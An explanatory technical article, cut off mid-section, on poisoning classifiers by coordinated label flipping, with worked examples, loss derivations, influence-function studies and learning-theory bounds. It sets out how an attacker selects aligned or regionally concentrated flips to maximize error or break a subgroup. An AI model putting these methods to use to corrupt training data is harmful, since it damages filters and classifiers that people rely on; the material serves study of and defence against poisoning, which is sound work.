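# Data poisoning by correlated label flipping: how coordinated changes to training labels damage classifiers, and how they are found and limited

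## Training labels, classifiers and the attacker's problem

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a machine learning system learns from. In label flipping, one form of data poisoning, the attacker changes the labels on some training examples but leaves the examples themselves unchanged. For instance, a spam message might enter the training set marked "not spam". A model trained on this data can make errors on new data that it would otherwise have handled correctly. The damage depends on how many labels the attacker flips and which ones. Flips whose effects reinforce one another can do much more harm than the same number of flips scattered at random. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2015), Xiao, Biggio and colleagues described a search for such sets of flips, which they called "correlated", and much of the later work starts from their formulation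 of the problem.

### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning, a training algorithm receives examples with the right answers, called labels, and adjusts a model until its outputs fit those labels well. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this classification when the labels are discrete classes. With two classes, the labels are −1 and +1. Each example x is a list of numbers called features, such as the counts of particular words in an email.

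The training error of a classifier is the share of training examples on which its prediction differs from the label in the training set. The test error, which is what matters in use, is the same share on new examples with correct labels. Wrong training labels widen the gap between the two errors. Suppose 20 of 200 training labels are wrong. A classifier that reproduces all 200 labels has a training error of zero but is wrong about 20 of the examples, or 10%. A classifier that gets every example right has a training error of 10%, because it disagrees with the 20 wrong labels, so someone who looks only at training error will choose the worse classifier.

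This is a case of overfitting, in which a model fits patterns in its training set that do not hold elsewhere. Flexible models overfit more easily than rigid ones. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, note that deep neural networks can memorize poisoned examples without losing much accuracy on clean ones, so good average accuracy is weak evidence that the labels were clean.

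The simplest classifier for seeing what flips do is the linear one. It computes

f(x) = w·x + b

where w holds one weight per feature, w·x is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights, and b is a constant. The prediction is +1 if f(x) is zero or more, and −1 otherwise. The decision boundary, the surface on which the prediction changes, is the set of points where f(x) = 0: a line if there are two features, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane beyond that. The weights fix the direction in which the boundary faces and b fixes its position. An attacker who wants to damage a linear classifier therefore has only two things to work with, turning the boundary and shifting it.

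### Support vector machines

Many different boundaries may separate the same two classes. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier whose boundary leaves the widest margin between them, with some violations allowed at a cost. Training an SVM means finding the w and b that minimize

½ ‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

where yᵢ is the label of example i and the sum runs over the training set.

The product yᵢ f(xᵢ) is positive when the prediction agrees with the label, and it grows as the point lies farther from the boundary on its label's side. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)), is zero when the product is at least 1 and rises linearly as the product falls below 1, so a product of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.6 and a product of −2 gives a loss of 3. The term ½ ‖w‖² keeps the weights small, which widens the margin, because the strip between f(x) = −1 and f(x) = +1 has width 2/‖w‖. The constant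 C sets how heavily violations (products below 1) count relative to the width of the margin. A large C makes the boundary bend to fit nearly every label, including wrong ones, while a small C allows more violations of every kind.

A flip changes only the sign of yᵢ. A point with a product of 2 is well inside its own class and has zero loss. After the flip, its product is −2 and its loss under the old boundary is 3, so retraining may move the boundary towards that point to reduce the loss.

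SVMs can also draw curved boundaries. An equivalent way to write the trained classifier is

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b

in which each training point votes for its own label with a weight αᵢ between 0 and C. The function k, the kernel, measures how similar two points are. The linear kernel is the plain product xᵢ·x, and it gives back the flat boundary. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is exp(−γ ‖xᵢ − x‖²), which equals 1 when two points coincide and fades towards zero as they move apart, at a speed that γ sets. Under an RBF kernel a training point has most of its say in its own neighbourhood, and the boundary can bend around small groups of points.

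Training points fall into three kinds according to their weights, and Xiao and colleagues use this division in their attacks. Reserve points have a product above 1 and a weight of zero, so deleting any of them and retraining would not change the boundary. Margin points have a product of exactly 1 and a weight between 0 and C, and they fix the boundary's position. Error points have a product below 1 and the full weight C. Their name is slightly misleading, because a point with a product of 0.4 is on the correct side of the boundary but inside the margin.

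Reserve points are of interest to an attacker because they contribute nothing to the classifier while their labels are right, but flipping a label can turn one into an error point that counts with full weight toward the wrong class. No single point can have a weight above C, however strange its label, although retraining also changes the weights of other points. Large damage therefore usually requires several flipped points that shift the classifier in the same direction.

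### Who can change a label

Labels often come from people the system's owner has never met. Spam filtering is the standard example. A Google spokesperson told Daily Dot that Gmail's filter relies on "machine learning powered by user feedback", and anyone with an account can give feedback. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview of attacks on Google's defences against abuse, Bursztein (2018) reported that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam messages as not spam. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He does not claim that any of them succeeded, but they show that real attackers try to flip labels.

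Other services ask users for labels directly. Xiao and colleagues cite PDFRate, an online tool for detecting malicious PDF files. Its users could submit a file, see the verdict and confirm or dispute it, and their answers could feed back into the classifier. Xiao and colleagues also mention "crowdturfing" sites, where customers pay workers to run spam campaigns. Researchers who build detectors for these campaigns take their training data from the sites themselves, whose administrators have an incentive to corrupt it. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) lists crowdsourced labelling by untrusted workers among the exposed cases. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) adds federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model and each user fully controls the labels on their own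 device.

Some attackers can control the training examples but not their labels. Someone who writes a malicious program, for example, can submit it to a threat intelligence platform, but antivirus engines assign the label. NIST treats this as a separate threat, called clean-label poisoning. Label flipping has one practical advantage over it, because the examples stay genuine. As Goldblum and colleagues note, this means the data contain no odd-looking artefacts for the victim to notice.

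### What the attacker wants

An attacker may only want the classifier to perform badly. The security literature calls this an availability attack, because people switch off a filter that errs often enough. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the spam filter SpamBayes useless with access to only 1% of the training messages, though they used specially written messages rather than flipped labels. Such an attack is hard to hide because a large drop in accuracy shows up in routine monitoring, as NIST observes.

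An attacker may instead aim to change only one or a few predictions. Nelson and colleagues also built an attack of this type, which kept a victim from receiving particular emails. NIST considers such targeted poisoning fairly easy for an attacker who controls labels, because the attacker can insert several examples that resemble the target, all with the desired wrong label, and the model will learn that label. Overall accuracy may hardly change.

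An attack can also fall between these and harm a subpopulation, meaning a part of the data that shares certain features or falls into one cluster. For example, a loan classifier could stay accurate on average but become unreliable for applicants from one district. In 2020 Goldblum and colleagues listed broader aims of this sort as largely unexplored, since most work had focused on either a single target or all the data at once.

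### The problem as an optimization

Let y be the list of true labels for n training examples, and z the list after the attack. The flip budget L is the largest number of labels the attacker may change, and the flip rate is L divided by n. For an attacker who wants the highest overall error, the problem is this:

choose z to maximize the error of f_z, measured against the true labels,

where f_z is the classifier that results from training on the labels z,

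and z differs from y in at most L places.

This is a bilevel optimization, meaning that one optimization is nested inside another. In the outer one, the attacker chooses the flips. In the inner one, the victim trains the classifier to minimize loss on the labels it receives. The two levels use different labels because a classifier that had learned every flip would appear accurate if the attacker scored it against z. For the attacker's other aims, only the outer line changes, to the average error over the chosen subpopulation or the loss on a single target.

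The attacker wants to maximize error on future data but, like the victim, does not have that data and must use a substitute. Xiao and colleagues use the training examples with their original labels, and score the model by its hinge loss plus the ½ ‖w‖² term. Paudice and colleagues give the attacker a separate validation set and maximize the average loss on it. The second choice is closer to the attacker's goal, but assumes that the attacker has clean extra data. Neither score is the same as the error rate. Hinge loss has no upper limit, so a boundary that misclassifies a few points by a wide margin can score higher than one that misclassifies many points by a narrow margin.

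Trying every set of flips to find the best one is impractical even for a small problem. One of the test cases in Xiao and colleagues has 200 training points and a budget of 20 flips. There are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 20 labels out of 200, and each choice requires a new training run. At a million runs per second, the search would take about 50 trillion years. Ranking the labels by the damage each flip does alone and flipping the top 20 would be quick, but the effects of flips do not simply add up, because once one flip has moved the boundary, the damage each of the others would do changes.

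Xiao and colleagues describe the task as an NP-hard subset selection problem with SVM training as a subproblem. NP-hard means, roughly, that a fast method guaranteed to solve every instance would also solve a large family of problems for which no fast method is known. The difficulty is in the outer level, choosing which labels to flip. The inner level, training an SVM on fixed labels, is a convex problem with no false optima, and standard software solves it quickly. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so an attack on one has to approximate the inner level too.

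Finding the most damaging set of label flips with certainty is NP-hard, but this does not protect the victim, because an attacker is usually content with a good set. It does mean that experiments can understate the worst case. When a search finds 20 flips that triple the error, the worst 20 flips do at least that much damage and possibly more.

The formulation also assumes that the attacker can retrain the victim's model at will, which requires the training data, the features and the learning algorithm. Paudice and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic in practice but defend them as a way to study the worst case. Xiao and colleagues assume the same perfect knowledge, and also that every label is equally easy to flip. This second assumption is generous to the attacker, who in their own spam example has an account and can relabel only the mail that arrives there. An attacker with less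 knowledge can train a surrogate model in place of the unknown target and hope that flips chosen using the surrogate also damage the target.

### What "correlated" means

The baseline is independent flipping, in which each label changes at random, regardless of the example's features or the other flips. "Correlated" flipping is harder to define because researchers use the word in several ways, seldom in its statistical sense. Xiao and colleagues say they use it "loosely", and their search does not compute a correlation coefficient.

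The paper mostly calls label flips correlated when they have a similar effect on the loss. Together, such flips increase the attacker's objective, and a flip that has little effect alone may have a large one when combined with certain others. Elsewhere, the paper uses the word for flips in both classes that all help rotate the boundary in one direction, so the shared effect is measured by an angle instead of the loss.

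In other work, "correlated" means that the flipped examples resemble one another, in that they are close together in feature space. The search in the 2015 paper grows "clusters" of flips, but these are just sets, and no step of the search measures the distance between the points.

"Correlated" can also refer to the direction of the change, as when an attacker relabels one class as another but never the reverse. The spammers who reported spam as not spam were doing this, even if their messages had little else in common.

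If two nearly identical examples are labelled +1 and −1, flipping both labels leaves the training set almost unchanged, so closeness in feature space does not by itself make flips dangerous. Flips are correlated if their effects on the trained classifier reinforce one another, whether or not they lie close together. Concentrated flips are correlated flips that also lie close together, so that the wrong label is in the majority in their part of feature space.

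## Why flips that pull together do more damage than independent flips

### What independent flips do

Suppose the flips are independent and every training label flips with the same probability η, below one half. An example with true label y then carries y with probability 1 − η and −y with probability η, so its average label is

(1 − η)y + η(−y) = (1 − 2η)y

At a flip rate of 10%, the average label keeps its sign and 80% of its size, and at 40% it keeps its sign and 20% of its size. The signal is weaker but still points to the same classifier. The flips also add some random error, but much of it cancels because different flips push the classifier in different directions.

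Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, turned this into a guarantee. Take a rule that is wrong on a share d of all examples. It disagrees with a training label if the rule is wrong and the label is right, which has probability d(1 − η), or if the rule is right and the label has flipped, which has probability (1 − d)η. The total is

η + d(1 − 2η)

The expected disagreement rises with d, so the most accurate rule still has the fewest expected disagreements, even though some of the labels are wrong. At a flip rate of 20%, a perfect rule disagrees with 20% of the labels and a rule with 10% true error disagrees with 26%. The gap is six points, compared with ten without flips. A learner can still find the better rule, but it needs more examples to tell the two apart.

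How many more examples the learner needs depends on how close the flip rate η is to one half. According to *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise*, about V/(εΔ²) examples are enough, leaving out logarithmic factors. Here ε is the error the learner will accept, Δ is ½ − η, and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of rules is. Raising the flip rate from 10% to 40% lowers Δ from 0.4 to 0.1, which multiplies this number by 16. Random flips mostly increase the amount of data the learner needs, and with enough data it can recover the accuracy.

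But the guarantee is for a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements with the training labels. Angluin and Laird prove that finding this rule is NP-hard even for very simple rules that output "yes" when every feature on some list is present. An SVM avoids this difficulty by minimizing hinge loss instead, but random flips can move the boundary that minimizes it.

The flip rate also has to be the same for all examples. Angluin and Laird show why with a case in which 10% of examples are of type a, 90% are of type b, and all are truly positive. Labels are wrong 60% of the time on type a and 48% of the time on type b, so the average rate is 49.2%, still below one half. The correct rule, "both are positive", disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. The rule "only b is positive" disagrees with 47.2%, so a learner that counts disagreements will choose it and be wrong on every example of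 type a. The labels flip independently, but the learner is misled because the flip rate depends on the features, which makes most labels on type a wrong.

### A worked example with 200 points

A small calculation makes it possible to compare flips that cancel with flips that add up. Take 200 training points with two features. The positive class centres on (+1, 0), the negative class on (−1, 0), and points scatter around their centre with a standard deviation of 1 in each feature. Only the first feature says anything about the class. The classifier is about the simplest there is:

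w = (1/n) Σ yᵢ xᵢ

with a prediction of +1 when w·x is positive. Multiplying each point by its label turns the negative class round onto the positive one, so the products yᵢxᵢ all scatter around (1, 0), and w is their average. The calculation ignores sampling error in the clean model and takes the clean w to be exactly (1, 0).

The predictions depend only on the direction of w. If w makes an angle θ with the first axis, the error rate is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −cos θ. For the clean classifier, θ is zero and the error rate is 15.9%, the lowest any classifier can achieve here because the classes overlap.

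Flipping label i replaces yᵢxᵢ with −yᵢxᵢ, which moves w by −(2/n) yᵢxᵢ, or one hundredth of yᵢxᵢ in the opposite direction. The factor of 2 appears because a flip removes a correct contribution and adds a wrong one. If the attacker flips 20 labels, a flip rate of 10%, without selecting on the first feature, the first coordinate of w falls from 1 to about 0.8, again a factor of 1 − 2η. The second coordinate depends on which points the attacker picks.

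If the attacker picks the 20 points at random, their second coordinates have random signs and a standard deviation of 1. The sum of these coordinates typically has a magnitude of about √20, or 4.5, so w shifts sideways by about 0.045. The error is still 15.9% after rounding.

An attacker could instead pick the 20 points that lie farthest out along the second axis, in either direction, at a root-mean-square distance of about 2.1. Each of these points has a much larger effect on its own, but about half push w one way and half the other. The typical sum is √20 × 2.1, or 9.4, which gives a sideways shift of 0.094 and an error of 16.0%.

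Finally, the attacker picks the 20 points with the largest values of yᵢxᵢ₂, where xᵢ₂ is the second feature. These are positive points high on the second axis and negative points low on it. Their products all have the same sign and average about 1.76, so they sum to 35. The sideways shift is 0.35, and the error rises to 18.0%.

| Flipped labels | Sideways shift, L = 20 | Error, L = 20 | Sideways shift, L = 40 | Error, L = 40 |
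|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.045 | 15.9% | 0.063 | 16.0% |
| Farthest out on the second axis, either direction | 0.094 | 16.0% | 0.114 | 16.3% |
| Largest yᵢxᵢ₂ | 0.35 | 18.0% | 0.56 | 23.2% |

The points in the middle row lie farther from the axis, on average, than those in the bottom row (2.06 against 1.76 for L = 20), so each flip moves w sideways by more. But the total shift is only about a quarter as large. An attacker who ranked points by the size of their individual sideways effect would therefore choose the middle row and produce a much smaller total shift.

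Doubling the number of aligned flips from 20 to 40 raises the extra error from 2.1 to 7.4 percentage points, even though the second 20 flips add less to the sideways part of w than the first 20. The sideways part grows from 0.35 to 0.56 while the useful part falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The boundary's angle depends on the ratio of the two, so the boundary turns by about 24 degrees with 20 flips and about 43 degrees with 40.

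Which direction does the most damage depends on how many labels the attacker flips. Instead of the sideways attack, an attacker could make flips pull together by choosing the points deepest inside their own class, those with the largest yᵢxᵢ₁, where xᵢ₁ is the first feature. With 20 flips, this lowers the first coordinate of w from 1 to 0.45, but the error hardly changes, at 16.0%, because a shorter w pointing the same way makes the same predictions. With 50 flips, the first coordinate falls to about −0.14. The classifier now points backwards and is wrong about 80% of the time, although three quarters of its training labels are correct. The sideways attack with 50 flips would give an error of about 27%.

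### Why the total shift counts squared

The averaging classifier is too crude for most real uses, but the same reasoning applies to logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns w·x into a probability. The derivation below relies on the definitions, not on experimental results. It treats the constant b as an extra weight on a feature that always equals 1.

Logistic regression minimizes the average of log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) over the training set, usually with a small penalty on large weights. Write m for the product yᵢ w·xᵢ. A flip changes the example's loss from log(1 + exp(−m)) to log(1 + exp(m)), and the difference between these is exactly m. So if the attacker flips the labels in a set F, the training objective gains the term

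(1/n) Σ yᵢ w·xᵢ, summed over F

whose gradient is (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ over the same set. The optimum moves to balance this new push. To a first approximation, the shift in the weights is

δ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ Σ yᵢxᵢ, summed over F

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective, which describes how sharply the objective curves as the weights change in each direction. This formula differs from the one in the 200-point example only by H⁻¹ and a factor of 2.

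Flipping an example's label always adds yᵢxᵢ/n to the gradient, however confident the model was. Deleting the example instead changes almost nothing if the model already classifies it with confidence, because its gradient is then close to zero.

Next comes the effect on the test loss, the average loss on new examples with correct labels. For a small shift δ the change is approximately

g·δ + ½ δᵀ H_test δ

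where g is the gradient of the test loss at the clean weights and H_test is its Hessian. A model trained on plenty of clean data with a light penalty is already close to the lowest test loss it can reach, so g is close to zero and the first term nearly vanishes. Most of the damage then comes from the second term. Substituting the formula for δ gives

(1/2n²) Σ Σ y_a y_b x_aᵀ M x_b, with a and b each running over F

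where M is H⁻¹ H_test H⁻¹. The double sum contains one term for every ordered pair of flips, including each flip paired with itself. With 20 flips there are 20 self-pairs, which never reduce the loss, and 380 pairs of different flips. If all the flips pull in the same direction with the same strength, each of the 380 terms is as large as a self-pair and the total is 400 units. If they pull in unrelated directions, the 380 terms are as often negative as positive, and on average about 20 units remain. The damage from aligned flips therefore grows as L², and the damage from unrelated flips grows as L.

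In the 200-point example, the squared sideways shift from 20 aligned flips is about 62 times that from 20 random ones. Alignment accounts for a factor of 20, and choosing points far from the axis accounts for the remaining factor of about 3. Going from 20 to 40 aligned flips multiplies the squared shift by only 2.5, rather than 4, because the attacker has already used the best points.

Random flips each tend to subtract a little of the true signal. This common part of the shift adds up across flips, so its contribution to the loss also grows as L². In the example, it only shortens w, which makes a logistic model less confident without changing its predictions, so the test loss rises while the error rate stays the same. The contrast between L and L² holds for the error rate only once this common part is set aside. An attacker who maximizes loss can likewise use the budget to lower the model's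 confidence instead of causing errors.

The approximation can fail in several ways. One is when g is not close to zero. The first term then dominates for small budgets, because it grows with L/n while the second grows with (L/n)². This is normal in a targeted attack, because the loss on a single example is rarely at its minimum. The effects of flips that push the prediction the desired way then roughly add up, so ranking flips by individual effect works much better than it does for an attack on overall accuracy.

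The formula is also less accurate for large shifts, because H changes as the weights move. In a model with one weight and no penalty, where yᵢxᵢ equals +1 for 90% of the training points and −1 for the other 10%, training gives a weight of ln 9, or 2.20, and H is 0.09. If an attacker flips a further 10% of the labels, all from the larger group, the formula gives a drop of 0.1/0.09, or 1.11. Retraining gives a weight of ln 4, or 1.39, so the real drop is 0.81. The wrong labels make the model less certain, which raises H, so further flips of the same kind move the weight less.

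The formula is only a guide for an SVM, because the hinge loss has no second derivative at its kink. For a neural network, H may not be invertible without some correction.

### Measured effects of groups

Most experiments on this question remove groups of training examples instead of flipping their labels. They usually start from influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how changing one example would alter a quantity such as the loss on a test example. The standard estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members, which leaves out every pair term.

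Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how accurate the sum is. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets, including spam, hospital readmissions and handwritten digits, and formed about 1,700 groups of training points per dataset, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data. In some groups the points shared a feature value or a cluster, some groups were random, and others consisted of points with a large estimated influence on one test example. The researchers then removed each group, retrained the model, and compared the actual effect with the estimate.

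The sums ranked the groups well. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was between 0.89 and 0.99 in every comparison. The sizes were often far off, however, and in most settings the sum underestimated the real effect. For k identical copies of one point, Koh and colleagues derive a close approximation to the true effect on a prediction:

true effect ≈ estimated effect / (1 − k·h)

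where h is, roughly, the share of the model's resistance in that direction that comes from a single copy. If h is 0.04, removing one copy has 1.04 times the estimated effect. Removing 20 copies has five times the estimated effect, because little is left to hold the model in place.

This correction does not apply directly to flips. Koh and colleagues note that the bias reverses when examples are added, so the sum then overestimates the effect. A flip amounts to removing an example and adding it back with the other label. In logistic regression the curvature of an example's loss does not depend on its label, so the two corrections cancel at the starting weights. The removal experiments are therefore not evidence that estimates for flips are also too low, and in the one-weight example above the estimate was too high.

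Koh and colleagues also show that the good rankings are not guaranteed. On artificial data with 120 points in 60 dimensions, they found pairs of points whose estimated effect on a prediction had the opposite sign to the effect under the more accurate approximation. They chose these pairs to break the estimate, as an attacker might.

In one case study, Koh and colleagues examined a model that decides whether a text says that a chemical causes a disease. Its training labels came from 28 simple rules, each of which gave only positive labels or only negative ones, and otherwise abstained. A rule's influence depended on how many examples it labelled and, surprisingly, not on how often it was right. They attribute this partly to class balance, because removing a rule with wide coverage helps the model on one class and hurts it on the other. An attacker who relabels in only one direction also disturbs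 this balance.

A newer study puts the pair terms back. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add the second-order part of the test loss to the usual sum. For logistic regression, the term for two examples a and b is

(p_a − t_a)(p_b − t_b) x_aᵀ M x_b

where t is the label written as 0 or 1, p is the probability the model gives to class 1, and M is the same matrix as in the derivation above. The term for a pair of flips has the same form, with y_a y_b in place of the first two factors.

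For two similar examples with the same label, the term is positive. Heo and colleagues call such pairs redundant because a positive term reduces the benefit of adding both to the training data. Two near-copies of a helpful example help hardly more than one. An attacker wants the loss to rise, so when both labels are flipped, the positive term adds to the damage. If the two similar examples have different labels, the term is negative. Adding both then helps more than their individual effects suggest, but the effects of flipping both mostly cancel out, as with the near-identical pair described earlier.

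Similar flips can still become redundant if the attacker measures damage by the number of test errors. Once the flips have made the prediction for a test example wrong, more flips that push the same way do not add another error for that example.

Heo and colleagues tested their estimate on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression on handwritten digits to ResNet-9, a small image network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They chose groups of training points whose effects would be hard to predict with the usual sum. Each group had 400 points (100 for the smallest dataset), consisting of a random training point and its nearest neighbours as measured by the model's outputs. They removed each group, retrained the model, and recorded the change in average test loss. The usual sum predicted these changes well on the digits, but its correlation with them was near zero on the harder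 combinations. Adding the pair terms raised the correlation in all six combinations, by as much as 0.67.

Koh and colleagues report correlations of 0.89 and above, but they mostly measured effects on single test examples, where the first-order term is usually large. Heo and colleagues measured average test loss, where that term should be small according to the derivation above. Koh and colleagues' largest groups were also 100 times the size of their smallest, which makes the groups easier to rank. Heo and colleagues used groups of similar points, all the same size for a given dataset. Their set-up is closer to an attack on overall accuracy with a fixed budget.

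Heo and colleagues also used the pair terms to choose training data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. From a pool of about 270,000 examples, they selected 5% for each of seven tasks. The average score was 66.9 with the pair terms and 63.0 with random selection. Without the pair terms, the same procedure picked the examples with the best individual scores, and the average fell to 57.3. This experiment added ordinary data and was not an attack, but an attacker choosing which labels to flip faces a selection problem with the same structure, and ranking labels one at a time probably wouldn't work much better there.

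### How much adversarial error any learner can tolerate

The 200-point example used one weak classifier, so it doesn't show whether a better learning algorithm could tolerate coordinated flips as well as random ones. Learning theory shows that in the worst case it cannot. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy under random label noise, as long as the noise rate stays a fixed margin below one half. Under adversarial noise, the error cannot be reduced below a certain level, however much data the algorithm has.

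Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied an adversary who, with probability η each time the learner asks for an example, may substitute any example with any label. They proved that a learner who wants an error below ε on each class can succeed only if

η < ε/(1 + ε)

Equivalently, no learner can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η), which is 11.1% when η = 10%. This holds for essentially every family of rules of interest, even if the learner has unlimited computing time and data.

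The proof constructs two cases that the learner cannot tell apart. Suppose two candidate rules differ only on two points, p and q. The first rule labels p positive and q negative, and the second does the reverse. If the first rule is true, p makes up 10% of the genuine positive examples and q makes up 10% of the genuine negative ones. The adversary controls one example in 11. It replaces the positive examples it controls with q, labelled positive, and the negative ones with p, labelled negative. Among the examples labelled positive, p and q then each appear one time in 11. If the second rule is true and the shares of p and q are swapped, an adversary who does the opposite produces the same data. The learner can only guess, and a wrong guess misclassifies 10% of each class.

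This adversary can insert new examples as well as flip labels, but it cannot choose which genuine examples it replaces. The nasty noise model of Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz removes that restriction and lets the adversary see the whole training set before choosing what to corrupt. The floor then rises to 2η, or 20% at a noise rate of 10%.

Label flips alone are enough to reach the factor of 2. Suppose 20% of the data are copies of a single point on which two candidate rules disagree. The attacker flips half of those labels, which is 10% of the training set. The point now has as many positive labels as negative ones whichever rule is true, so the learner has to guess, and a wrong guess means errors on 20% of the data. Each flip counts twice because it removes a correct label and adds a wrong one, as in the averaging classifier.

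Xiao and colleagues cite both floors in their introduction, but they give η/(1 − η) as the bound for stochastic label noise. Kearns and Li prove that bound for malicious errors. They contrast such errors with random label noise, for which they cite results by Angluin and Laird showing that a learner can tolerate any fixed rate below one half. Random noise imposes the η/(1 − η) floor only if every example the learner receives has the same label, because all the errors then go in one direction and nothing cancels them.

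Kearns and Li also show that, with a large enough sample, any rule that comes close to minimizing disagreements with the training examples has an error below ε if the malicious error rate is below ε/4. At a rate just under 2.5%, a learner can still get its error below 10%, though finding the rule may take impractically long. For the finite families of rules they study, the unavoidable damage is therefore roughly proportional to the share of corrupted examples.

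The floors apply to the best possible learner on data arranged to suit the adversary, where some rule is perfectly accurate, so these figures can't be used to predict what an attack will do to a particular dataset. The damage may be much smaller on real data, and in the worked example 20 sideways flips out of 200 added only about two percentage points of error. A poor learner can also have a much higher error rate than the floor. At a flip rate of 25%, the floor for nasty noise is 50%, but the averaging classifier was wrong about 80% of the time when the flipped points were those deepest inside each class.

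## Flips concentrated in one region or subgroup

In the worst case for label flips described above, 20% of the data sat on a single point and the attacker flipped half of the labels there. Real datasets rarely contain that many copies of one example, but they do contain regions of similar examples, and wrong labels can outnumber right ones in such a region. A classifier that relies on nearby training examples will then make errors throughout the region, while its accuracy elsewhere may hardly change.

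### Majorities among neighbours

The clearest case is the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the k training examples closest to a new one and predicts the commonest label among them. Suppose that k is 11, that there are two classes, and that all 11 neighbours carried the right label before the attack. The prediction is wrong if at least 6 of the 11 labels have flipped. When each label flips independently with probability η, the chance of this is

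Σ (11 choose j) η^j (1 − η)^(11 − j), summed over j = 6 to 11

If 20% of the training labels are flipped at random, a majority of a test example's 11 nearest neighbours have wrong labels about 1.2% of the time, so the classifier loses very little accuracy. But if the attacker instead flips every label in a region that holds 20% of the data, all 11 neighbours of a typical test example there have wrong labels. The classifier fails on the whole region, and the overall error is 20%.

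The attacker needs to flip only a majority of the labels in the region. The table shows what happens when an attacker who can flip 20% of all labels spreads random flips over regions of different sizes. It excludes test examples near the edge of the region, which have some neighbours outside it.

| Region's share of the data | Flip rate inside the region | Error inside the region | Error on all test examples |
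|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 40% | 24.7% | 12.3% |
| 40% | 50% | 50.0% | 20.0% |
| 30% | 67% | 87.8% | 26.3% |
| 25% | 80% | 98.8% | 24.7% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 20.0% |

Of these options, flipping about two thirds of the labels in a region with 30% of the data does the most damage. An attacker who placed the flips so evenly that every neighbourhood in the region held exactly 6 wrong labels could raise the error to about 37%, but this assumes such precise placement is possible. In the 200-point example, by contrast, flips that pulled the weights in one direction changed predictions far from the flipped points.

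Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, derived the calculation for any number of classes. Let c_i be the share of a test example's neighbours whose true label is i, and let P(j|i) be the probability that a changed label i becomes j. A neighbour then carries label j with probability

q_j = (1 − η) c_j + η Σ P(j|i) c_i, summed over all classes i

The classifier is right when the correct label appears more often than any other among the k neighbours. Its accuracy on the test example is therefore the total multinomial probability, under the q_j, of all label counts that meet this condition. The formula treats the neighbours' labels as independent draws, which is a simplification, but its predictions closely matched the accuracy of real nearest-neighbour classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10.

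With more than two classes, the choice of wrong label also matters. If 80% of the labels in a ten-class problem are replaced with a class drawn at random from all ten, the correct label still makes up 28% of a typical neighbourhood and each wrong label 8%, so the correct label is usually still the most common. If every changed label in a class goes to the same wrong class, the wrong label becomes the most common once the flip rate passes 50%. An attacker can therefore create a local majority more easily by using one wrong label throughout the region.

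### How closely neural networks follow their neighbours

A neural network does not look up neighbours, so the nearest-neighbour calculation applies to it only if training produces similar behaviour. Drory and colleagues argue that it does for convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time. For their main evidence, they trained networks on data with wrong labels and compared the softmax output, a network's class probabilities, with the mix of labels near each test example. With ten classes and 30% of the labels redrawn at random, about 73% of the labels in a neighbourhood should be correct, and each wrong class should account for about 3%. The networks' outputs were close to these values.

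This result is weaker evidence for the neighbour account than it looks. When labels are wrong at the same rate everywhere, any model that recognizes the true class minimizes its training loss by outputting 73% and 3%, whether or not it relies on neighbours. The test with concentrated flips is more informative because the label mix differs between regions. In that test, outputs for examples in clean regions differed from those near the flipped cluster, as the neighbour account predicts.

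Drory and colleagues also trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 data and compared its output distribution for each test image with the distribution of labels among the image's nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer. The two were close, but the researchers chose the number of neighbours separately for each image, between 10 and 300, to give the best match, which makes the agreement look closer than it would with a fixed number.

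To create concentrated flips, the researchers first trained a network on clean labels and used its last hidden layer to represent each training image as 256 numbers. They then divided each class into clusters with k-means, a method that groups points around a chosen number of centres, and gave every image in one cluster the same wrong label. Ten clusters per class gave a flip rate of roughly 10%, and two gave roughly 50%.

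With 20% of MNIST labels changed, a network reached about 100% accuracy when the changes were random and about 80% when they were concentrated. The two attacks also differed in the labels they assigned, since the random changes went to any class and the concentrated ones all went to a single wrong class. But random flips to a single wrong class also did little damage until the flip rate approached 50%, which suggests that location caused most of the gap.

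Drory and colleagues call the formula a first-order approximation for networks, less accurate than it is for nearest-neighbour classifiers. It doesn't give the number of neighbours, k, that corresponds to a particular network. They instead drew curves for different values of k and found that the network's accuracy followed their general shape, which is a looser test than predicting one curve in advance. They made this comparison for random flips on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, but tested concentrated flips only on the first two. They also stopped training early on the smaller datasets to keep the networks from memorizing wrong labels, so a network trained for longer might resist random flips less well.

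### Attacking a chosen subgroup

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack that makes a model fail on one subpopulation while it keeps working on the rest. The attacker can add to the victim's training data but cannot see or change the existing data. The attacker also has a separate dataset from the same source and usually knows the design of the victim's model.

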